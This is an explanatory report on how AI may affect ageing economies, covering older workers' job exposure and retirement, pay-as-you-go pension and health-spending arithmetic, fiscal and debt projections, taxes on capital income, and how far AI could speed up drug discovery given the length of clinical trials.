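The Asian countries with the oldest populations tend to be well prepared to use AI, while the least prepared, such as Laos, still have young populations and decades to catch up. Countries in between face the greatest difficulty. In 2050 Thailand will have the same share of older people as Japan had in 2023, but it is less ready to use AI and has far less wealth to fall back on. It is also ageing very quickly, with the share of Thais over 60 taking only 18 years to double from 10% to 20%.

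AI can do less of the work in poorer countries, where more people are farm labourers, builders and cleaners. In richer Asian countries, many people are managers, teachers or computer specialists, whose work AI is more likely to assist than to replace. Robots could eventually take over some manual jobs, but where wages are low, firms save little by buying them.

Adopting AI late may also do harm. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, use an IMF model in which well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster right away. Poorer countries fall behind, and the gap is temporary but can last a long time. A young country could wait for cheaper technology, but Thailand's workers will retire on schedule whether or not its firms have adopted AI.

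### Whether AI lengthens or shortens careers

Small changes in when people retire have large economic effects. If the average career lasts 40 years, retiring a year earlier shrinks the workforce by about 2.5%. That is more than half the size of the 4% loss of income that the OECD area faces by 2060 because a smaller share of its population will be in work. Retiring a year later would bring a similar gain.

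Several studies suggest that older workers are less at risk from AI than younger ones. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* (André and Schief, 2026) uses an OECD survey of adults' skills to compare exposure to AI at different ages. Overall exposure is highest in mid-career, but exposure to automation is higher among the young and falls rapidly with age, because AI tends to complement experience. For example, a lawyer with 30 years' practice can spot mistakes in a contract drafted by AI, while a trainee may have been hired to do the drafting that AI can do.

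American data show a similar pattern. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* finds that older people are more likely than younger people with similar education to have jobs that AI affects but cannot easily take over, such as judge or lawyer. AI also affects the jobs of telemarketers and legal assistants, but it could take those over much more easily.

Korean employment figures fit this as well. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* reports on a Bank of Korea study that tracked about 16 million members of the national pension scheme. Young people lost some 200,000 jobs in three years, mostly in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000, including 146,000 in exposed industries. Part of the difference is due to there being fewer young Koreans than before. Older workers'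 advantage may fade, since a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff.

If AI made older workers more productive, the oldest countries would gain most. Jae Won Lee and his co-authors tested this by raising the age of peak productivity by five years, from 45 to 50 in South Korea and from 50 to 55 in the United States. Growth rises in South Korea, where so many workers are older. It falls in the United States, because the change also makes younger workers relatively less productive and there are more of them. Making young Koreans 10% more productive as well hardly changes the result.

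Sanzenbacher's evidence on when people leave their jobs is less reassuring. He used an American household survey to check whether employed people aged 55 and over were still working a year later. His sample was first interviewed between 2014 and 2025, excluding the pandemic, and he adjusted for education, pay and other differences. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people whose jobs scored 18 points higher on a scale of exposure to AI were 0.55 percentage points less likely to stop working within a year. After the launch, this gap shrank by 0.50 percentage points, almost to zero.

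The table shows his estimates of what AI exposure did to the chance of stopping work in six occupations.

| Occupation | Chance of stopping work within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
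| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |

If these chances stayed the same every year and nobody returned to work, a 55-year-old programmer would work another 9 years on average instead of 11.5, and a home health aide 6.5 years instead of 6.8. The effect is probably smaller, because some of those who stop will find new jobs.

Most of them do not seem to have chosen to leave. Unemployment accounted for a large part of the increase, while the number who said they had retired barely changed. Sanzenbacher warns that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs and made the effect of AI look larger than it was. Hiring by AI start-ups could have hidden some of the effect. His results also fit with the evidence that experience protects older workers, because a 60-year-old's job can become less safe and still be safer than a 25-year-old's.

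Losing a job is more serious for older people because they find it harder to get another. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) notes that past automation hurt older workers more. In South Korea, 43% of prime-age workers who lost a job that AI complements found another of the same kind within a year, compared with 35% of older workers. Among people who lost jobs that AI could replace, half of the prime-age group but almost none of the older group found other work exposed to AI. Only a quarter of the older group found jobs that AI hardly affects. Chang and colleagues based these figures on data from 2010–22, so the results could differ for workers displaced by generative AI.

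Sanzenbacher cites one study suggesting that pressure to learn to use personal computers led some people to retire early, and another finding that those who were comfortable with computers worked longer. Lee and McKibbin cite a survey in which 17% of Americans aged 50 and over used generative AI at work, half the rate among workers under 40. Training could therefore determine whether AI keeps many older workers in work for longer or leads them to retire early.

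## Whether faster growth pays for pensions and health care

Someone who loses a job at 58 and never finds another stops paying into the pension system years early. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, so other workers have to make up the difference. Pensions and related benefits for older people cost the average OECD country 9.4% of GDP in 2023, about a fifth of government spending, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. AI could make these countries richer, but whether that makes pensions easier to pay for depends on how they rise and on who earns the extra income.

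### Why growth alone does not lower contributions

A pay-as-you-go scheme balances when

contribution rate × average wage × number of workers = average pension × number of retired people

Dividing both sides by total wages gives

contribution rate = replacement rate × retired people per worker

The replacement rate here is the average pension divided by the average gross wage. The OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2025* (2025) calculates that a man who started work in 2024 and always earns the average wage will get a pension of 52% of that wage in the average member country, so 50% is a realistic example. At the OECD's old-age dependency ratio for 2023, 31 retired people for every 100 workers, workers must pay 0.5 × 0.31 = 15.5% of their wages. At the ratio for 2060, which is 52 for every 100, they must pay 26%.

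The formula for the contribution rate does not include productivity. If AI doubles wages and pensions rise in line with them, contributions and pension costs both double, so growth cannot bring the rate back to 15.5%.

Workers can still end up better off. They keep 84.50 of every 100 dollars of pay at the lower rate and 74 at the higher one, so their take-home pay rises as long as wages grow by more than about 14% in total, which is less than 0.4% a year over 37 years. If wages grow by 0.7% a year, the OECD's baseline for productivity, wages and pensions will both be 29% higher in 2060, but take-home pay will be only 13% higher. If AI adds another 0.4 percentage points a year, take-home pay will rise by 31% and pensions by 50%.

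The example understates the burden on workers because it counts everyone of working age as employed. If only three-quarters of them had jobs, the contribution rate would rise from 21% to 35% as the population aged, and wages would have to grow by 21% before workers' pay after contributions increased.

A government could instead hold the contribution rate at 15.5% and let pensions fall behind wages. With 52 retired people per 100 workers, the average pension would then be 30% of the wage instead of 50%. Pensioners could buy as much as before only if wages grew by 68%, or 1.4% a year until 2060. That is twice the OECD's baseline, so AI would have to add 0.7 percentage points to annual wage growth.

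Lithuania raises pensions in line with total wages, and Japan adjusts them for the falling number of contributors, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. The growth rate of total wages is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the average wage and employment. If AI raised the average wage by 1% a year while employment fell by 1% a year, total wages would stay roughly flat and there would be no extra money for pensions.

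### What changes when pensions follow prices

The most common rule in OECD countries is that a pension rises only with prices once someone has retired. Faster wage growth then lowers the contribution rate, because pensions already being paid fall behind wages.

Suppose everyone's pension starts at half the average wage and then follows prices through a 20-year retirement. If there are equal numbers of pensioners at each age and wages grow by g a year more than prices, then

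average pension ÷ new pension = (1 − (1 + g)^−20) / (20 × ln(1 + g))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 0.91 when wages grow by 1% a year and 0.83 when they grow by 2%, so the faster growth cuts the cost of pensions relative to wages by about 9%. With 52 retired people per 100 workers, the contribution rate would be 23.6% in the slower case and 21.5% in the faster one, compared with 26% if pensions followed wages.

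An extra percentage point of wage growth, which is more than most economists expect from AI, would therefore save workers about 2% of their pay. The saving would stop growing after 20 years, because by then everyone drawing a pension will have retired after the faster growth began.

This saving comes entirely from letting pensions fall behind wages, and the oldest pensioners fall furthest behind. Someone who retired 20 years ago on half the average wage would now have a pension worth 41% of the average wage if wages had grown by 1% a year, but 34% if they had grown by 2%. The pension would still buy the same food and clothes, but less care, because carers' wages rise with everyone else's.

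Indexing to prices can also give people with almost identical careers unequal pensions. Suppose AI raises wages by 10% in one year, and one colleague retires just before the rise and another just after. If new pensions follow wages, the second gets a pension about 10% higher for life. *Indexing public pensions in progress to wages or prices* argues that only wage indexation avoids such gaps, though a scheme would have to grant less generous pension rights to afford it.

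The OECD's figures for five countries show how much the rules vary.

| | Past earnings, when the pension is first worked out | Pensions in payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rise with wages until age 60 and with prices from 62 | Rise with prices |
| Germany | Rise with wages | Rise with wages, minus an adjustment linked to the scheme's finances |
| France (main scheme) | Rise with prices | Rise with prices |
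| Sweden (notional accounts) | Rise with wages | Rise with wages minus 1.6% |
| United Kingdom (basic pension) | Do not affect the amount | Rise with prices, wages or 2.5%, whichever is highest |

France would save the most from an AI boom. Its main scheme bases a pension on the best 25 years of earnings and adjusts those earnings only for prices, so faster wage growth makes even a new pension smaller relative to current wages. For someone who always earned the average wage, wage growth of 2% a year instead of 1% lowers the starting pension by about 11% relative to current wages. Pensions also rise only with prices during retirement, which brings the total saving to about 19%, though the full saving would take more than 40 years to build up.

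Germany and Sweden would save little from faster growth, because an extra percentage point of wage growth raises their pensions by about a percentage point too. British pensions never rise more slowly than wages, and they rise faster in years when wage growth is weak, so a boom helps the Treasury only by making those years less common.

Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026) reports that Kent Smetters, director of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects faster growth to have little effect on US Social Security spending because claims follow average wages. Only new pensions follow wages, but the 20-year example still supports his conclusion. In that example, an extra point of wage growth lowers the cost of pensions by about 7% relative to wages in the first ten years. Social Security makes up a fifth of federal spending, so the saving would be about 1.4% of the federal budget.

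The programme's trustees already expect real wages to grow by 1.8% a year over the next ten years, compared with 0.9% a year over the past 20, before growth slows to 1.1% (American Academy of Actuaries, 2026). Even so, they project a deficit in each of the next 75 years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why health spending rises with income

Health spending tends to rise with wages, although no law requires it to. When wages rise elsewhere, hospitals have to pay nurses more to keep them from taking other jobs, which is the Baumol effect again. People also want more treatment as they get richer. A family whose income doubles may well pay for a better hip replacement or a new cancer drug, though it will not eat twice as much.

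Politics adds to the pressure. Health costs have historically risen faster than GDP, and governments have tended to increase subsidies as insurance has become more expensive (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, assumes that the growth rate of Medicare spending per person will eventually equal that of GDP per person plus an extra amount.

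Productivity growth can therefore cancel out of health spending's share of income, much as it cancels out of the pension formula. If a country spends 10% of its income on health and this spending grows one percentage point a year faster than income, the share reaches about 13.5% after 30 years, whether income grows by 1% a year or 1.5%. Faster growth still leaves the country better off. For every 100 dollars it earned at the start, it has 135 dollars left after paying for health care if income grows by 1.5% a year, compared with 117 at 1%.

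Health spending does not move exactly in step with income. The Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* says that lower GDP projections helped to raise the projected cost of Medicare's cover for doctors and drugs as a share of GDP. If that spending always moved in proportion to GDP, lower GDP projections would not have raised its share.

AI might weaken the link by making health care cheaper. Administration accounts for a quarter of spending in American health programmes, according to *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026). If AI cut those costs by 40%, it would save 10% of the total. That would offset only about ten years of health spending growing one percentage point a year faster than income.

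AI could also increase public spending on pensions and health care. Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) modelled how it might affect American programmes for older people by changing death rates, the price of health care and demand for care. Their estimates for 2044 ranged from an increase in the annual deficit of 1.63% of GDP to a decrease of 0.82% of GDP, which is only about a ninth of that year's deficit.

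Expensive health care also weakens the pension system. American employers provide part of their staff's pay as health insurance, which is exempt from Social Security contributions. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College notes that as these benefits grow, taxable wages shrink as a share of total pay. The cost of Social Security therefore keeps rising as a share of taxable wages, even though it roughly stabilises as a share of GDP.

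### How far a boom would reduce deficits and debt

The Trump administration is counting on growth to shrink the budget deficit, which it assumes will halve over ten years. It assumes that the economy will grow by 3% a year, while others expect 2%. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) reports that AI seems to play a significant part in this forecast, along with higher tariffs and lower interest rates.

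The most detailed test of that hope is a ten-year model by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution. They simulated four scenarios:

- a broad productivity boom like those that earlier technologies brought
- a boom that disrupts the labour market
- a boom in which AI mainly affects health
- a combination of all three.

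A traditional once-in-a-generation boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Most of the reduction would come from higher output, which lets the government collect more tax without raising rates. The growth rate of GDP affects the deficit far more than anything else in the model.

AI could also bring five changes that an ordinary boom would bring to a lesser extent or not at all. Bove gives figures for most of them.

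| Change | Effect on the budget | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | More people draw Social Security and Medicare | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Displaced workers | Fewer people pay tax on wages, and more need support | 6 million fewer people in work by 2036 |
| Income shifts from wages to capital | The average tax rate falls | Personal income tax brings in 52% of federal revenue, corporate tax about 6% |
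| Higher interest rates | Debt costs more to service | About $60 billion by 2036 |
| An AI arms race | Defence spending rises | More than $350 billion over ten years |

Together, these five changes could cancel more than half the gain. A deficit that would otherwise have fallen from 6% of GDP to 2% would then stay above 4%. Bove puts the gain at $2.2 trillion before the changes and $1 trillion or less after them.

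Most of that loss probably comes from the labour market. Defence averages about $35 billion a year, so defence and interest together account for less than $100 billion. Three million more pensioners would cost roughly $70 billion a year at today's average benefit, plus their medical care. The remaining several hundred billion dollars would come from lost jobs and lightly taxed profits. Longer lives would matter more after 2036, since medical advances would have had only a few years before then to increase the number of older people.

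Reason (2026) reports a more modest gain from growth. An extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would raise tax revenue in 2036 by $834 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. That is about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit projected under current policies.

The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimated what would happen if AI added half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in businesses outside farming, on top of the small AI effect the CBO already includes. GDP would be 16% higher after 30 years, and debt would be 136% of GDP instead of 175%.

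Only 2 of those 39 points come from extra tax revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Part of that slower growth comes from the price indexation of Social Security, and part from an assumption that governments will let spending in areas such as defence and schools fall relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that they will. Over the past six decades, revenue and most spending outside the big benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP. If voters insist that pensioners and public services share in the faster growth, much of the improvement disappears.

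An AI boom that also raised employment would reduce the combined government debt of OECD countries in 2036 from roughly 150% of output to about 140%, according to an early estimate given to Reuters by Filiz Unsal, a deputy director at the OECD. Debt is 110% of output now, so it would still rise by about 30 percentage points. Higher wages and higher employment would both raise pension contributions, but Unsal also said that wages are more likely to rise if AI does not increase employment, so governments may not get both.

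Other forecasts for the United States reach similar conclusions. In modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, debt levels off as a share of the economy only if productivity grows strongly and there is no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". Growth would still make a large difference to debt. Kevin Khang of the asset manager Vanguard expects debt to be about 120% of output by the late 2030s if AI succeeds and 180% if it disappoints.

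### What happens if wages lag behind output

In the pay-as-you-go example, wages grew as fast as productivity. Suppose instead that wages fall from 60% of GDP to 50%, because more of the income from AI goes to the owners of companies, software and machines. At a contribution rate of 26%, pensions drop from 15.6% of GDP to 13%. The scheme still balances, but pensioners, like workers, fall behind the rest of the economy.

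To keep pensions at 15.6% of GDP, workers would have to pay 31% of their wages. The government could raise the same money with a tax of about 5% on capital income, which now makes up the other half of GDP.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI stop contributing, and they may also receive smaller pensions when they retire. The OECD calculates that five years of unemployment lowers an average earner's pension by 7% in its typical member country, and by more than 10% in South Korea and several others.

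Workers in Italy build up pension rights in notional accounts, which record their contributions but hold no money. The accounts grow in line with GDP, but the contributions that fund pensions come from wages. If AI raised GDP faster than wages, the pensions Italy had promised would grow faster than those contributions.

General tax revenue suffers too, because most governments tax capital more lightly than labour. Dynan and colleagues examined a more extreme scenario for the United States, in which AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth but all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They estimated a tax rate of about 10% on income from new investments that earn only a normal return, and about 28% on income from existing assets and unusually high profits, counting both corporate and capital gains taxes. They averaged the two rates to get 19%, then lowered this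 to 15% to allow for evasion. The rate would have been 25.9% if the extra income had gone to the wealthiest fifth of households through both work and capital.

This difference roughly halves the benefit to the government. Debt after 30 years is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than the CBO projects, but it would be 94 points lower if the income were taxed at 25.9%. An AI boom of this kind would double the extra productivity growth and still leave debt well above today's level.

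### Ways to pay for pensions out of capital income

The most direct remedy is to tax capital more. In the United States, the tax scholar Zachary Liscow would mainly raise existing rates on high incomes and company profits, and end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherit. Others prefer an annual tax on wealth, but it is unclear whether the constitution allows a federal one.

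Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and therefore growth. Owners of capital can also move their money abroad, so a country that raises these taxes alone collects less revenue and loses more investment than if other countries did the same. This matters especially in an ageing country, which needs investment to replace retiring workers.

A tax on consumption would fall on the same fortunes later, when their owners spend them. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely on such taxes more as the wage share shrinks. A government could introduce one after AI companies had made their largest profits and still collect a good deal of the money. But pensioners pay consumption taxes too, so they would pay for part of their own pensions unless the tax exempted moderate spending.

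Some economists and campaigners want to tax AI directly, through its computing power, data or use. The tax would target the industry that gains most. It would also make AI more expensive and slow its spread, which some supporters want, but slower adoption could prevent AI from making up for ageing. Governments would have to decide what counts as AI, which will get harder as companies build it into ordinary software.

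Governments could use the new revenue to replace payroll taxes. In the United States, abolishing these taxes would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ and give firms less reason to replace them. Dynan and colleagues object that Americans regard Social Security as something they have earned by contributing, and that a pension paid from general taxes might be politically easier to cut.

Funded pensions give workers a share of capital income without a new tax. A fund invests each worker's contributions in shares and bonds, so if AI raises profits, future pensioners benefit. These schemes are compulsory for future retirees in 11 OECD countries, and Ireland began enrolling employees automatically in 2026.

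Funded pensions work less well for the people AI is most likely to harm. Contributions come out of wages, so people who lose their jobs stop saving, and low earners never save much. A country that switches to funded pensions also has to support people who have already retired, so one generation pays for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pension funds may also miss some of the gains from AI. Private companies held 19% of American corporate capital in recent figures, up from 8% in 2000, and much of the new wealth from AI is building up in these companies before ordinary savers can buy their shares.

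A public investment fund could own shares on behalf of everyone, including people without jobs. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages over taxes. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits but want to reward their shareholders, so they would find it harder to avoid paying a government that owns shares than one that taxes profits. A later government would also find it harder to give up the shares than to cut a tax rate.

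If the fund could spend 4% of its value each year, it would need to be worth 65% of GDP to cover the missing 2.6% in the earlier example. A government that borrowed to build it would be betting that shares will return more than its debt costs, and any losses would fall on the taxpayers who already support pensions. Raising taxes instead would meet the usual objections, long before the fund paid anyone a pension. Politicians might also use the fund to favour particular companies.

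Individual accounts are another way to share ownership. The government could give everyone a claim on the fund at birth, forbid them to sell it, and turn it into a regular income when they reach old age. Unlike an ordinary pension, this income would not depend on how long someone had worked. People might feel little ownership of money they could not touch, but if they could sell their claims, some would have nothing left by retirement.

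## How much AI could speed up medical research

The cost of retirement also depends on how much medicine lengthens lives and keeps people fit for work. AI already shortens the search for new drugs, but doctors still have to test each drug on patients. Those tests take longer than the search, and about nine in ten drugs fail them.

### From a target to an approved drug

The search for a new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that researchers think helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. If one seems effective and safe enough, a company tests it in people.

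Phase I trials mainly test whether the drug is safe, in a small number of people. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in patients. Phase III trials are meant to confirm this in a large group, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment. A regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

Developing a new drug takes 12 to 15 years, according to *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), in which OpenAI argues that its technology can revive medical research. Human trials take up more than half of that time. OpenAI puts the median for clinical development at 8.3 years, while ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. The FDA's review takes about 10 months, down from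 almost 27 in 1992.

Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) estimates that about 35% of drug discovery projects produce a drug that reaches trials, and that 9% to 14% of those drugs win approval, so only 3 to 5 projects in every 100 end in a new medicine. Each success costs about $2.5 billion, including the cost of failures.

OpenAI uses a lower success rate for drugs that enter trials, 7.9%. The table shows roughly where the unsuccessful drugs drop out. Its Phase II rate comes from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and its Phase III rate comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. For Phase I, the table uses 50%, which is within BioSpace's range of 40% to 65%.

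| Stage | Share of drugs that pass | Drugs left, out of 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | about 50% | 50 |
| Phase II | 29% | 15 |
| Phase III | 58% | 8 |
| Review | more than 90% | 8 |

Phase II trials show that most promising drugs don't work. A drug can reach its target and do no harm, yet leave the disease unchanged because the target mattered less than researchers thought.

### Why each new drug has cost more

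The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, with the cost of developing a drug roughly doubling every nine years. Drug researchers call this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes how computer chips keep getting better.

The tools of drug discovery improved over the same period. OpenAI notes that one method of making new molecules became 800 times more productive and reading DNA became a billion times more efficient. If a shortage of molecules or genetic data had been the main obstacle, drugs should have become cheaper.

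OpenAI blames specialisation for slowing research. As knowledge accumulates, scientists spend longer in training and learn a narrower field. Biomedicine now has more than 20 fields, each with its own journals and vocabulary, so a scientist who studies a protein may never meet one who studies the related disease. AI that can draw on the literature of every field could help connect what they know.

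Past success is another likely reason. Effective older drugs stay on the market and become cheap, so a new drug for high blood pressure has to improve on treatments that already work well, and companies need large trials to detect small improvements. Amodei makes a similar point about cancer, where the average new drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects that doctors must weigh against the benefit. Trials have also become longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–13 to 90 months in 2014–18.

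How much AI could help depends on which of these explanations matters most. If the main problem is specialisation, AI could reverse the trend by connecting fields. If it is that each improvement is small and expensive to prove, finding more drugs of the same quality would hardly help, and AI would have to find much better ones.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, starting from the day when AI can match the best scientists. He means AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, directing the robots or technicians who carry them out, and inventing new methods, rather than software that only analyses data for biologists.

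His main reason is that he thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. His best example is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use it in their immune systems, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. The delay came from a failure to see the connection, not from slow experiments.

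Amodei adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Most do not depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the resulting cures would prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers.

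He also explains why he does not forecast a hundredfold increase:

- Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years.
- Biological data are often ambiguous, because thousands of other processes affect whatever a scientist is trying to measure.
- The body is so complex that changing one part of it has unpredictable effects.
- Regulations and bureaucracy slow down clinical trials.
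- Some discoveries need earlier ones, and scientists have to repeat experiments before they learn what they need.

Amodei therefore thinks a century of progress in a single year is very unlikely. But he thinks better tests on cells could eventually replace some animal experiments and so shorten the delay.

He calls the tenfold figure a guess, and CRISPR supports it less than it seems to, because we know only in hindsight that the connection was worth making. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out of thousands of oddities in bacteria, most of which led nowhere. AI could examine all of them, but someone would still have to test the promising ones in a laboratory.

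OpenAI makes a less dramatic case and gives more examples. About 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and three-quarters of them use it to find and compare scientific papers. In one case, the immunologist Oral Alpan noticed that a patient taking dupilumab, an eczema drug, could suddenly eat wheat after two decades of severe reactions. Alpan's practice then found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on the drug. Before anyone had published this, a colleague gave an OpenAI model an anonymized description of the first case, and the model ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments.

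Finding new uses for old drugs could be one of the quickest ways for AI to help patients. Dupilumab has already passed its safety tests, so doctors only need to show that it works for another disease. But eight patients are too few to prove that, and OpenAI chose its examples to promote its product.

The paper's best evidence concerns AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A 2025 study found that researchers who built on it submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures than comparable colleagues. This is a large gain, but far less than a tenfold increase.

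### How much faster a laboratory could work

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, looked for the ceiling. They work at the Medical University of Vienna and a neighbouring research centre. They imagined a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of mental work such as reading, planning, analysing data and writing. The other 12 months go on laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes that nobody can hurry, such as the growth of cells or tumours. Their formula is

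total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + biological waiting time

To choose their speed-up factors, Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 measurements of AI speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either modest or enormous. AI made consultants 1.3 times as fast and programmers 2.2 times as fast, but one system wrote an encyclopedia article in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. The researchers used a factor of 2 for current AI. For a future AI that works on its own, they used 100 for mental work and 25 for laboratory work.

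The table gives the length of the project in months.

| | Laboratory work as now | Twice as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Twice as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The project takes 19.5 months with today's AI, which is 1.8 times as fast as the original, and 3.6 months with the most advanced AI, which is ten times as fast. Waiting for biological processes takes up 8% of the original project but 83% of the 3.6-month version. Because this waiting lasts 3 months, even infinitely fast AI and robots could make the project at most 12 times as fast.

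The maximum speedup depends heavily on how much waiting a project involves. If all 12 months of laboratory work were spent waiting for mice to age, AI could make the project at most three times as fast. Studies of old age are more likely to involve such long waits than studies of single proteins.

The model also treats ethics approval and publication as mental work that AI can do 100 times faster. But ethics committees take an average of 50 to 138 days, depending on the study. If they kept to that pace, the maximum speed-up would drop from ten times to between four and seven times. Journal publication would come more than six months after the first public draft, though other scientists could use the results before then.

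Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight researchers who had led projects published in leading journals whether the highest speed-ups were plausible. Their own projects had taken an average of 72 months, twice as long as the model project. Seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments, and seven thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for generating hypotheses. They were more hopeful about paperwork. All eight thought other scientists' ability to absorb the changes would limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

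Eight people are a very small sample, and experts in immunology may not be good at predicting AI. The study may also be too cautious, because it doesn't consider that computer simulations could replace some experiments. This may not always work, because, as one of the researchers pointed out, the time needed to take blood from 200 people can't be shortened.

The tenfold ceiling from Hebenstreit and colleagues applies to how quickly one project could finish, while Amodei's similar forecast is for the number of discoveries per year. If AI ran twice as many projects at once, discoveries could double without any project finishing sooner. In both cases, a discovery would still need much more development before it became a medicine.

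### Why the slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover and another 7 years to get through trials and review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even if discovery took no time, the whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because trials and review would still take 7 years. The table shows what happens if trials become shorter too.

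| Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | – |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 5.6 years (a fifth shorter) | 6.1 years | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.5 years (half as long) | 4 years | 3 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times |

The same arithmetic limits growth when AI can do only part of the economy's work. It also helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where proofs can be checked without experiments.

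The last row uses Amodei's assumption that a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year. His forecast depends on this assumption. If trials and review still took seven years, only the drugs that AI discovered in the first three years would reach patients within his decade. Doctors could still be prescribing mostly old medicines at the end of it, even if biologists had learned a century's worth of new facts.

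People who work in drug development tend to agree that clinical trials are the main obstacle. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, one of them says that companies rarely lack interesting ideas and that the hard part is testing them. OpenAI also calls trials the longest, most expensive and most failure-prone stage. It cites an estimate that AI could shorten them by more than 20% by finding suitable patients, improving trial designs and predicting which treatments will fail.

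More detailed estimates of the savings are smaller. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* reports an estimate by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development that AI could cut about 10 weeks from the development of a cancer drug. The center modelled Phase II and III trials monitored by an AI agent from the software company Medable. In the model, the agent reduced hospital visits, sped up enrolment, finalised the data sooner and saved up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials.

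The ten weeks Tufts expects AI to save is less than 3% of seven years, and staff could use up some of that time checking the agent's work. Meanwhile, the IQVIA Institute, which tracks the drug industry, found in its 2026 report that trials had become longer and the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months, which is more than the saving Tufts expects from AI.

Slow trials delay the benefits of AI but don't necessarily reduce them. If AI finds a drug in 2030 and trials take seven years, the drug will reach patients in 2037, eight years before the period when the OECD expects ageing to slow growth most. After the first drugs arrive, the number that follow each year matters more than the delay, and that number depends on how many drugs enter trials and how many succeed.

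### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Better drugs could increase the number of new medicines even if trials took as long as they do now. In the earlier example, 8 of 100 drugs were approved. If AI doubled the success rate, 16 would be approved, and companies would spread the cost of failures over twice as many successes.

Early results suggested that AI might speed up medical research. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, far above the historical average. By the end of 2023, 24 of these molecules had finished Phase I and 21 had succeeded. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the usual range, the chance of at least 21 successes would be about 1 in 75.

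About 40% succeeded in Phase II. BioSpace compares this with an industry average of 29%, but notes that the companies had completed only ten trials. At that average rate, four or more of ten trials would succeed about a third of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

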